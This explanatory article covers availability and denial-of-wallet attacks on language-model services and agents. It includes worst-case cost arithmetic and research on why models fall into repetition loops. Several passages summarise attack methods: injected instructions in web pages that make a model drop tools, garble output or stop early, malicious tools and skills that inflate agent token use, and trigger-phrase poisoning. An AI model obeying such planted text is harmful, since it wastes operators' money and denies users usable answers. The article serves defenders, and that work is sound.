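# Availability attacks on language models: runaway loops, exhausted capacity and worthless output

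## What availability means for a language-model service

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies run these models on accelerators, which are processors built for neural-network arithmetic, and sell access to the models. Other companies use that access to build chatbots, search tools and coding assistants. An availability attack tries to stop such a service from giving its users timely, affordable and usable output. An attacker can occupy the hardware with pointless work, run up the bill, or leave the service running but make its answers useless.

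Computer security has long worked with three properties. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn what they shouldn't know. Integrity means that nobody can improperly change what a system stores or does. Availability means that the people entitled to use a system can use it. For years, research on attacking neural networks dealt mostly with confidentiality and integrity, for example by extracting training data or making an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) turned to availability, which they called "the third leg of the security triad", and found language models surprisingly vulnerable. Much of this vulnerability comes from how the models produce text.

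### How a model produces a reply

A model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, so the number of characters in a message is a poor guide to the work it causes. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "Athazagoraphobia", whose 16 characters make 4 tokens. A single typing error raises that to 7, and a string of the same length that alternates letters with slashes takes 16.

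The model writes one token at a time. Let x be the input and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ the tokens written so far. Together these form the context, which the model uses to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one, yₜ, appends it to the context and runs the model again for the next token. So every token after the first depends partly on text the model wrote. This usually keeps a paragraph coherent, but it also means that a mistake stays in the context and affects what follows.

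A reply can end in two ways. The vocabulary includes an end token, which has some probability at each step like any other token, and the reply finishes when the software picks it. Otherwise, the software stops at a length cap set by the provider or the application's developer, even mid-sentence. The end token is not guaranteed to come up, and no one knows beforehand how many steps a reply will take, because that depends on which tokens are picked along the way.

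Many current models also write reasoning tokens, in which they work towards an answer before giving it. Services often hide these from the user and charge for them all the same, so a one-line answer can have thousands of tokens behind it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks that waste computation, point to earlier work in which reasoning models deliberated at length, and repetitively, over the sum 2 + 3. (Nobody was attacking them.)

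An agent adds another loop around this one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2 E2025, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (by calling a function, for instance) and includes the result in the next prompt. One request to an agent may trigger dozens of model calls, and some of the text that enters the context may come from web pages or files that strangers control.

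Serving a request takes two stages, which strain the hardware differently. In the first, called prefill, the accelerator processes all the input tokens together. Prefill and any time in a queue make up most of the time to first token, which is how long the user waits before output appears. In the second stage, called decode, the accelerator runs the model once per output token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Throughout, it holds intermediate results in memory (the KV cache). It normally works on many people's requests at once, so one long reply can delay others.

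The pseudocode that Shumailov and colleagues give for a 2020-era translation model has the same reading and writing stages. It encodes the input once, then enters a loop that ends only when an end-of-sentence token appears. By their analysis, the computation in the loop grows with the input length multiplied by the output length. An attacker who burdens the reading stage with a very long input has to send that input, whereas a short input that produces a very long reply takes almost no effort to send and leaves the provider with all the work of the writing stage.

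### Three harms, and who bears them

Who an attack harms depends on who runs each part of the service. The provider runs the model. The application operator builds a product on it, such as a customer-service bot, and the user talks to the product. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model is both provider and operator, and a programmer who calls a model directly is both operator and user.

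The most familiar harm is that the service slows down or stops. Users notice first, through long waits and failed requests, and the operator then has a product that does not work. The provider loses throughput, the amount of useful work its machines do in an hour. The same harm can occur without an attack. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation its reasoning would need together saturated capacity and disrupted the service. (Their source is a short post on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, so this diagnosis is uncertain.) When a model runs on a phone or in a vehicle, there may be no provider involved, but Shumailov and colleagues warn that an attacker could still drain a phone's battery or delay decisions that a self-driving car needs within a tight deadline.

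An attack can also leave the service running but produce a ruinous bill. This is usually called denial of wallet. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, describes it in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* as exploiting the pay-per-use pricing of cloud AI services. Who bears the cost depends on the contract. An operator that buys tokens pays for each one an attacker causes, and it cannot pass the cost on to customers who pay a flat monthly fee. A user who supplies their own paid account to an agent bears the loss personally. Providers are exposed wherever they charge by the query because, as Shumailov and colleagues observe, such prices are based on the average energy a query uses, and an attacker's queries use far more.

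Protecting against one of these harms can expose an operator to the other. A hard monthly spending limit caps the operator's bill, but an attacker who exhausts the limit on the third of the month takes the product offline until the next month. If the operator instead adds machines automatically when demand rises, response times may stay normal, and the operator may discover the attack only when a large bill arrives.

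In the third kind of harm, the service answers promptly and at the usual price, but the answers are worthless. They may be empty, garbled, or hallucinated, meaning that they state invented or unsupported things as fact. The user bears most of the harm, by wasting time or making decisions based on bad information. The operator pays for the useless tokens and then has to handle the complaints. The provider may not notice, because its machines are healthy, its requests complete, and the measurements that would reveal an overload look normal.

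### Where worthless answers meet integrity

Some security engineers would object that a wrong answer is a failure of integrity, not availability. NIST's definitions allow for both views. Vassilev and colleagues describe an "availability breakdown" as an attacker's attempt to disrupt other people's "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". In an "integrity violation", the attacker forces the system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Taken literally, these definitions overlap, because worthless output may be what the attacker wants. The taxonomy also lists data poisoning and prompt injection under both headings, because one technique can serve several goals. Its other categories are privacy compromise, which covers confidentiality, and, for generative systems, misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get round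 the owner's restrictions on a system.

Availability and integrity attacks can differ in scope. Poisoning attacks, which tamper with a model's training, count as availability attacks when they degrade the model indiscriminately and as integrity attacks when they change its behaviour on a few chosen inputs. In an early example, researchers created training examples of spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter learned to flag legitimate mail as spam. Each error is a misclassification, but enough of them force people to switch the filter off.

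The taxonomy applies similar reasoning to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues class these attacks as availability attacks when they leave a model unable "to generate helpful outputs" or give it a slow task to do before it answers. Other instructions forbid the model to use a tool such as search, have it swap characters for lookalikes so that later software calls fail, or make it end its reply before it has written anything. Availability attacks can therefore produce too little text as well as too much.

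NIST lists incorrect summaries, answers dictated by the attacker and the suppression of particular sources under integrity. Incorrect summaries are an awkward fit for that category, because a summarising tool that returns arbitrary falsehoods is no more useful than one that returns a blank page. It is arguably worse, since a user who sees a blank page knows that something has gone wrong. A possible reason for the placement is NIST's observation that integrity attacks are often subtle and the user may not notice them.

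A defender can usually tell an availability attack from an integrity attack by asking what output would satisfy the attacker. An attacker who would accept any useless answer is targeting availability, while one who needs a particular falsehood, such as a recommendation for a fraudulent product, is targeting integrity. Poisoning that makes a model produce degenerate output only when a query contains a trigger phrase is harder to classify. Vassilev and colleagues class it as targeted, which makes it an integrity attack. But if the phrase is the name of a company's main product, nearly every query to that company's support bot would fail, and customers would consider the service down.

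### From sponge examples to the 2026 OWASP list

Attacking a neural network by driving up the energy or time it uses is a fairly recent idea. The "sponge examples" of Shumailov and colleagues are inputs that use as much energy or time as possible for their size. The team found them with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a pool of random sentences, measures the energy or time each one takes to process, keeps the top tenth as parents, splices and mutates them to make new sentences, and repeats. One version estimated energy or time from the model's internals. Another used only measured energy or time, and any customer of an online service can observe how long a response takes.

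On two sentence-classification tasks, sponge inputs at most roughly doubled a graphics processor's energy use. The effect was larger in translation because the attacker could lengthen the output as well as the tokenised input. For one English-to-German system, sponge inputs multiplied energy use by about 31, while random strings of the same size multiplied it by only 1.4. On a pronoun-resolution task, random text raised energy use to 13.5 times the normal level, compared with 26.6 times for sponge inputs, so an attacker could get part of the effect without any search.

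The team then tried Microsoft's commercial Azure translator without knowing how it worked internally. With inputs of only 50 characters, the slowest response went from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and some translations ran to thousands of characters. This 6,000-fold increase is often quoted, but it is so large largely because the starting time was so short. A six-second delay annoys one user, but it threatens a service only when an attacker sends many such requests. All four separate runs found such inputs, which makes a fluke unlikely. The team reported the problem to Microsoft and argued that designers should plan for the worst case as well as the average one.

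Practitioners took up the subject once language models were in wide commercial use. OWASP (2023) placed "Model Denial of Service" fourth in its first Top 10 for language-model applications. The full entry, OWASP's *LLM04*, describes an attacker who uses exceptional amounts of resources, which worsens service for everyone and raises the host's bills. Its scenarios are not limited to floods of requests. In one, a tool gathering information for a harmless question encounters text on a web page that causes it to make many more page requests.

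For the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry "Unbounded Consumption" and moved it down to tenth place. OWASP now described the weakness as an application letting users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one use of a trained model), regardless of who they are or what they intend. This expanded the entry to include denial of wallet. It also added model theft, in which someone sends enough queries to build a copy of the model. Model theft does not stop anybody from using the service, and it belongs with the other attacks only because a limit on queries helps against all of them.

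The third edition came out in August 2026. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth and misinformation from ninth to seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributed the rise of unbounded consumption to the resources and costs needed to tackle it. The security vendor Invicti says the new entry centres on cost asymmetry, the gap between what the attacker and the victim each spend, and on the resources that reasoning models can drain.

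The rankings reflect what practitioners worry about, and only partly what happens to them. OWASP (2026) checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for this edition, and the two did not always agree. Prompt injection came first again, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone, while misinformation was among the leading risks by that measure. The misinformation entry covers any credible-looking output that is false, incomplete or unsupported, and OWASP's listed causes include ordinary hallucination, ambiguous prompts and biased data. Most of that involves no attacker, so the incident counts show that worthless answers are common but are little help in estimating how often somebody causes them on purpose.

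### Overthinking and unbounded drift

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways that attacks that waste computation can make a reply too long. In overthinking, the reply stays on task and is still heading toward a normal stop, but it uses far more words or reasoning than the task warrants. In unbounded drift, the task no longer reliably governs the reply, the reply no longer moves toward an end, or both. The typical signs of drift are repetitive loops, text that keeps extending itself, and exchanges in which components keep triggering each other.

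Length alone does not distinguish overthinking from drift. A 20,000-token proof may be exactly what the user wanted, while a reply that repeats one sentence is drifting once the repetition takes hold, even if a length cap soon cuts it off. A reply can also pass from overthinking into drift, and the survey then classifies it by whichever mechanism does more to prolong it.

Zhang and colleagues do not apply the boundary strictly. They define overthinking as preserving normal stopping behaviour, but include in it some attacks on reasoning models that interfere with termination. They describe the scheme as a unifying abstraction, not a complete partition. It also leaves out worthless answers that are short and take little compute to generate, because the survey covers only excessive generation.

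Even so, distinguishing overthinking from drift is useful to someone defending a service, because the two look different from outside. Overthinking resembles legitimate work, since each paragraph is relevant and the reply ends by itself. The only evidence may be that an easy question used as much computation as a hard one. Drift is often easier to recognise, because a loop repeats itself, but it may not end by itself. Some of the earliest attacks on translation systems made small changes to the input that delayed the end token, so the output ran on towards the maximum length. In that state, the length cap determines how much computation the request uses.

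## Calculating the most a request can cost

A defender can work out the worst case before anyone attacks, using published prices and the length limits in force. For a single reply, the formula is:

cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Reasoning tokens count as output, so a bill can rise even when nobody has changed the application's code. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Claude Opus 4.8 but with it on Opus 5, where the reasoning is billed at the full output price.

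In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page listed these prices for the company's Claude models, in dollars per million tokens. (The cache columns matter for agents, and come up below.)

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
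| Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.01 |
| Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.625 | 0.05 |

On Opus 5.5, an ordinary question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs 1.4 cents. A request costs the most when its input and output are both as long as the system allows. Opus 5, the previous model, accepts up to 1 million tokens of input and produces up to 128,000 of output, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If Opus 5.5 has the same limits, its most expensive request costs $4.00 for input and $2.56 for output, or $6.56 in total. Even if an attacker sends only 1,000 tokens, a reply that runs to the output limit brings the cost to $2.56, about 183 times that of the ordinary question.

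Some options multiply these prices. Anthropic charges double for its fast mode and 10% extra for processing in the United States. Its *Pricing* page confirms that the two surcharges stack, which would bring the $6.56 request to $14.43. Prompt length can also raise the rate. If a Haiku 5.5 prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even by one, every token in the request costs five times as much. The calculation should use the highest rate a request can reach, even if its usual rate is lower.

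### Agents that reread their history

Each time an agent calls the model, it usually sends everything that has happened so far in the task. Suppose the agent starts with c tokens of context and each turn adds d more. The model reads c tokens on the first turn, c + d on the second, and c + (k − 1)d on turn k. Over n turns, the d's add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2, so:

total input = n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

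*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of denial-of-wallet attacks on agents, derives the same formula. With c = 2,000 and d = 1,000, the model reads 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens over 10 turns and 200,000 + 4,950,000 = 5,150,000 tokens over 100 turns. Ten times as many turns therefore cost about 79 times as much, because for long runs the total grows with the square of the number of turns.

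Real values of c are often higher. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before the user's own request. The value of d depends on what the agent reads, so a stranger who controls a page or file has some control over d. Anthropic estimates 2,500 tokens for an average web page and 125,000 for a research paper PDF. If every turn added a 125,000-token document to the starting 2,000 tokens, the eighth turn alone would read 877,000 tokens.

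The next table shows what the worked example costs on Opus 5.5. It stops at 999 turns because the context then reaches 1 million tokens. It excludes the cost of output, which at 200 tokens a turn would add only 40 cents to the 100-turn run.

| Turns | Input tokens, full history | No caching | Everything cached | History trimmed to 10,000 tokens, no caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65,000 | $0.26 | $0.07 | $0.26 |
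| 100 | 5,150,000 | $20.60 | $1.51 | $3.86 |
| 999 | 500,499,000 | $2,002 | $104.90 | $39.82 |

### What caching and trimming change

With prompt caching, the provider keeps its intermediate results for text that it has already processed, and charges much less when a later request begins with the same text. Park and colleagues split the cost of a call into four parts:

cost = p_r·R + p_w·W + p_u·U + p_o·O

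R is the number of tokens read from the cache, W the number written to it, U the number of new input tokens that the agent doesn't cache, and O the number of output tokens. Each p is the matching price. In the 100-turn example, the agent writes 101,000 tokens to the cache once and reads 5,049,000 from it, which cuts the bill from $20.60 to $1.51.

Caching makes the squared term cheaper but doesn't remove it. In the records of real coding sessions that Park and colleagues examined, cache reads grew from 30% of the cost in short sessions to 73% in the longest ones, despite their low price per token. At similar context sizes, runs with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much as those with fewer, because every call rereads the context, even to fetch one line of a file.

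The discount can also disappear. Anthropic's standard cache entries last five minutes, and writing one costs 25% more than ordinary input. If a slow tool leaves more than five minutes between turns, the agent has to write the whole history to the cache again each time, and the 100-turn run costs $25.75, more than it would have cost without caching. Changing earlier text also invalidates the cache from that point on. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that cache reuse fell to 1% or less in applications that often reorder or replace their context. A monthly forecast can reasonably assume the discount, but a worst-case estimate should price every input token as a cache write.

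If the software trims the context so that it never exceeds W tokens, n turns read at most n·W tokens, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of turns. But trimming on every turn keeps invalidating the cache, so the trimmed run in the table costs more than the cached one at 100 turns, though it costs less at 999. An operator can get some of the benefits of both trimming and caching by trimming rarely and removing a lot each time.

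The agent may also need what the software removes. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) cites a case in which software compressed 18,282 tokens to 122 and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no context at all. (Dadhich works for a company that sells context management.) Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran the same tasks with the full history, with old tool results deleted, and with short factual summaries in place of those results. Keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with deleted history succeeded twice, and agents with summaries succeeded 10 or 11 times. Summaries look like the better choice. These tasks were short, and the savings should be larger on long ones.

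### When every request looks normal

The 2026 OWASP list, as quoted by SC Media, illustrates this growth with a session whose first turn costs about $0.001 and whose hundredth costs around $0.50. Every request stays within the rate limits, but the total over many sessions, or very long ones, reaches hundreds of dollars.

These figures fit the formula. At $4 per million tokens, $0.001 buys 250 tokens of input and $0.50 buys 125,000, so the conversation would have to grow by about 1,260 tokens a turn, which is a few pages of text and not suspicious. If the cost rises steadily, one session costs about $25 and a dozen cost about $300. The illustration seems to leave out caching. With Opus 5.5's cache prices, the hundredth turn would cost about 3 cents.

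Operators have to add up the cost of the whole run to notice the problem, and many don't. Microsoft points out that most cost-control tools check one request at a time, and that the bill arrives too late to stop the spending.

### Amplification factors

Researchers usually describe an attack's strength by its amplification factor, the resources a request uses under attack divided by the resources the same task normally uses. Published factors are hard to compare because researchers count different things.

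*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports amplification factors of up to 658, counting only output tokens. The researchers modified tools so that agents made long chains of wordy tool calls before completing the task. Mistral Large had the highest factor, going from 87 tokens to 57,255. Llama 3.3 produced more tokens under attack, 81,830, but its factor was only 315 because its normal answer was 260 tokens long. A defender who ranked the two models by amplification factor would therefore misidentify the more expensive one. The experiment also shows why limiting reply length isn't enough for an agent. Zhou and colleagues capped each reply at 16,384 tokens, but with a cap of M tokens per turn, a task that takes n turns can still produce n·M tokens.

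Zhang, Xia and colleagues report a much bigger number, 14,293, but they divide a session's total input by the input of its first call. Ordinary long sessions also score highly on that measure, and the harmless 100-turn example above would get 2,575. Their dollar figures are more informative. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, which is 136 times the 2.5 cents of the most expensive normal session.

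An attack can multiply tokens and dollars by different factors, because a cached token costs far less than an output token. *SkillBloat* (2026) tested malicious "skills", which are files of instructions that a coding agent loads. It reports that token use rose by a factor of up to about 76, and that the cost of one simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41, a factor of 26.

The denominator is also uncertain. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs of a coding agent differed by a factor of 30 in tokens, although its own repeated runs varied by a factor of only 1.34. When runs can vary this much, comparing one normal run with one attacked run proves little, so a defender should compare averages over many runs of each.

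An amplification factor also leaves out what the attack cost the attacker and how much the victim can afford. With a factor of 600, a task that normally costs a hundredth of a cent costs 6 cents.

### Over-generation factor and stall rate

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proposed measures for single replies that don't need a normal run for comparison. The over-generation factor is the number of tokens in the reply divided by the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model is designed to handle at once. The stall rate is the share of replies that reach the length cap without producing an end token.

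The stronger attack, on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, raised the average over-generation factor from 0.66 to 2.70 and the stall rate from 2.3% to 46%. Phi-3 has a window of 4,096 tokens, so 2.70 means about 11,000 tokens. On a model with a window of 1 million, a reply of the same length would have a factor of 0.011. The factor measures how far a model has run past its design limits, which made sense for the small open models in this benchmark, but it is nearly useless for estimating a bill on a current model because it leaves out input and price. It isn't a good guide to time either, because Llama 2 7B wrote shorter replies than Phi-3 but took longer on average (289 seconds against 220).

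The stall rate depends on where the tester puts the cap. A low cap counts long but legitimate answers as stalls, while a high one misses replies that ramble for thousands of tokens before stopping. On the Pythia model, 7.6% of attacked replies were at least four context windows long, or 8,192 tokens, but only 0.3% stalled. A high stall rate is still a useful warning that replies are ending only when they hit the cap, which then determines their cost.

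### Who pays, and whether the attacker does

Researchers first described denial of wallet before commercial language models existed, in serverless computing, where a customer pays for computation by use and an attacker can run up the bill by triggering the customer's code. Charging by the token makes the same attack possible on language models, but only for an attacker who can spend from someone else's account. A metered customer who sends expensive prompts from their own account pays for them, though they might still slow the service down for other people.

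Attackers can avoid paying in several ways. They can use a free chatbot, whose operator pays for the tokens. They can steal an access key and leave its owner with the bill, a scenario described by the security company Forcepoint, according to SC Media. They can also plant text where a victim's agent will read it, which costs about as much as hosting a web page, and the victim pays for each turn the agent then takes.

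Under flat-rate pricing, the seller bears the cost of heavy use. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 both by the token and through subscriptions. *What will a Claude Fable 5 agent run cost?* (2026) reports that when its predecessor, Fable 5, came out, the programmer Simon Willison used $110.42 worth of tokens at list price in one day on a $100-a-month plan. Anthropic's own cost may have been much lower. Willison was a legitimate customer, but an attacker on the same plan could use as much computation as its limits allow while risking at most the monthly fee.

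Charging by the token protects providers better than the per-query prices that worried Shumailov and colleagues, because a long reply costs the customer more than a short one. But on most current models, Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one, while the part of the computation that relates tokens to one another grows with the square of the context length. A provider can therefore lose money on very long requests even when the customer pays for every token.

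## Why generated text falls into loops

A reply can run to its length cap without an attack. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 4 models ordinary requests, such as listing the 88 constellations or the episodes of a television series. The smallest model, E2B, fell into repetition in 7 of 8 attempts to list the constellations. In one reply, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was Volans. Some of the larger models' replies repeated a single short phrase until they reached the length cap.

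### How a repeated phrase becomes more likely

Suppose a model has written "I love oranges." and then writes "I love" again. "Oranges" is now more probable than it was the first time, because the context contains an example of what follows "I love". If the software picks it, the context then contains two examples, which makes a third copy even more probable.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on a model with 750 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They fed it sentences repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. After a single copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than before. The average probability rose with each further copy until it levelled off. Even strings of random tokens became more probable, but the probability of sentences that were likely to begin with rose faster and higher.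 A model's own output is mostly probable text, so the model is especially prone to repeating it.

The probabilities in this table are invented. They show how the effect could build up for a phrase of ten tokens.

| Copies already in the context | Chance that each next token continues the copy | Chance of another complete copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 85% | 20% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |
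| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

The last column is the middle one raised to the tenth power, because all ten tokens have to match. Early on, the repetition will probably stop on its own. If the chance of another copy stays at 99%, the model writes 99 more copies on average, or almost 1,000 tokens. The end token also becomes less likely, since it shares the remaining 0.1% of the probability at each token with the rest of the vocabulary.

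Newer models show the same effect. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on up to 200 copies of the repeated text. The odds of continuing the repetition rose steeply over the first few copies in all of the models, and in most they kept rising slowly after that.

Researchers usually attribute the copying to induction heads. Attention heads are components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier place where the same text occurred and raises the probability of the token that came next there. This helps a model reuse an unusual surname or follow a format after seeing two examples. In a loop, every copy gives the head another place to copy from. Zhang and colleagues describe research on "repetition neurons" that often act on the signals from these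 heads. Those in the middle layers detect repeated patterns, and those in later layers strengthen the copying.

There may be no single loop circuit that an engineer could find and switch off. Lazaridis and colleagues reversed the effect of one neuron in Gemma 4 E2B, which removed all 13 loops from the 128 replies they had used to choose the change. In 96 replies to other prompts, the change reduced the number of loops only from 6 to 4, and three of those four were new. The neurons that seemed most important also varied from one looping reply to another.

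### Repetition as a fallback

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but not why the model first repeats itself. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain. When a model lacks the fact it needs, repeating text that already fitted the context is still a plausible way to continue.

They tested this by asking for more facts than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. On 95 questions of this kind, the open research model Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, and then repeats. Larger models and models with more training repeated themselves less and hallucinated more. When asked about people who didn't exist, Pythia models with under a billion parameters hallucinated about 15% of their answers, while larger ones hallucinated over 30%.

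The list of constellations fits this pattern. But Ivgi and colleagues inferred the model's uncertainty from the questions they asked, and they note that its probabilities may not reflect that uncertainty. Some models also loop after they have found the answer, which is harder to explain by a lack of knowledge.

### Looping in reasoning models

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 replies of up to 30,000 tokens each to every problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At 0, it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At 1, it picks each token with the probability the model assigns to it.

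The team counted a reply as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. A looser test, requiring a sequence of ten units to appear ten times, would have raised one model's rate from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the additional replies that they inspected were harmless and had reused an algebraic expression.

These were the rates at temperature 0:

| Model | Parameters | Replies that looped |
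|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

Looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at high temperatures. Smaller models in a family looped more. Distillation, which trains a small "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher", also seemed to affect looping. Both OpenThinker3 models looped much more than their teacher, QwQ. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.

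Hard problems usually caused more loops. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its replies to the hardest problems and 13% of its replies to the easiest. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easier problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it, which happened more on problems they could solve.

In one experiment, the researchers cut off a reply by the smaller OpenThinker3 model just as its final loop began, then had both this student model and its teacher continue from there five times. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. On another problem, they cut the reply after the student had already been repeating itself for a while, and this time all the teacher's continuations looped too. A repetitive context can apparently cause loops even in a model that rarely loops by itself.

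### Two ways that learning errors cause loops

To study the cause in isolation, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mazes. In each maze, a path runs from a start point to a hub, where five corridors lead to five end points. The model receives a list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write a walk to the goal. At each point, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. These walks are a simplified version of reasoning that sometimes makes progress and sometimes starts again.

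Most moves are easy to learn because there is only one way forward. At the hub, however, only one of the five corridors is right, and the model doesn't learn which. It therefore splits the 0.7 probability of entering a corridor evenly, giving each 0.14. The jump back keeps its full 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it every time and the walk alternates between start and hub. If the easy move has probability p and the model can't distinguish n alternatives, each alternative gets (1 − p)/n. Greedy decoding picks the easy move whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three corridors are enough.

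Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion. At temperature 0, the trained model reached the goal 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a corridor at random. When the researchers shortened the corridors, the model learned the correct turn and the loops disappeared.

The second mechanism can cause loops even without a hard choice. In another version of the maze, the training walks tried corridors at random until they found the goal, so a perfect learner would give each corridor a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave some corridors slightly more and others slightly less, and it usually favoured the same ones each time it returned to the hub. Under greedy decoding, a small preference is enough to send every walk down the same corridor. The most-visited corridor averaged about 12 visits, and only 44% of walks reached the goal.

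The model was not simply copying its last choice. The second-ranked corridor, which greedy decoding doesn't pick, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. When the researchers changed the training walks to slightly favour unvisited corridors, greedy decoding stopped looping and always reached the goal.

Self-reinforcement can make either problem worse. In one version of the first maze, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however often the walk had already looped. After the team made one in a thousand training examples an endlessly looping walk, that probability climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. (These maze figures come from a corrected version of the study, which fixed an error in how the models were trained.)

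Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that the maze is much simpler than real reasoning, where it is hard even to list the possible next steps. The experiments show that these mechanisms can cause loops, but not how many loops in real models come from each.

### Why a higher temperature is a stopgap

At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the first maze, where the jump back has probability 0.3 and each of the five corridors has probability 0.14, the walk enters a corridor 10% of the time at temperature 0.2, 52% at 0.5 and 70% at 1. A higher temperature therefore breaks the loop, but only one of the five corridors is right, and all five remain equally likely.

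Raising the temperature can leave replies longer than they need to be. In a version of this maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong corridors, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. In the second maze, where the learning errors were small, walks at temperature 1 were as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature works well when the model is already nearly right. The OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer replies than their teacher at high temperatures, so an operator who raises the temperature may turn an obvious loop into overthinking.

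When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature on Pythia-12B, the model repeated itself less but hallucinated more and gave fewer correct facts.

### Newer models and the effect of size

For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems intended to provoke loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% of them, Doubao Seed 1.6 on 16%, and the worst open model on 62%. The commercial models rarely looped on AIME problems or general exam questions. Those models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to their successors.

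Unlike Pipis and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. This may be because they combined numerical loops, which repeat digits, with statement loops, which repeat sentences. In the two families of reasoning models that they tested at three sizes, statement loops were rarer in larger models, falling from 45% to 36% in the distilled Qwen models and from 10% to 4% in Qwen3. Numerical loops didn't follow this pattern, and in Qwen3 they rose from 19% to 26%. Numerical loops also persisted at temperature 1.

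In the Gemma 4 tests, reasoning sometimes made looping worse. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in 5 of 8 attempts with reasoning on and in none with it off. With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often kept correcting the same uncertain fact without settling it. One reply included the words "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", but kept looping. Such a reply may never repeat itself exactly, so a loop detector can miss it.

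*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that longer reasoning tended to be more repetitive. The extreme case was Qwen3.5-4B, whose reasoning was most repetitive on the tasks where it performed worst.

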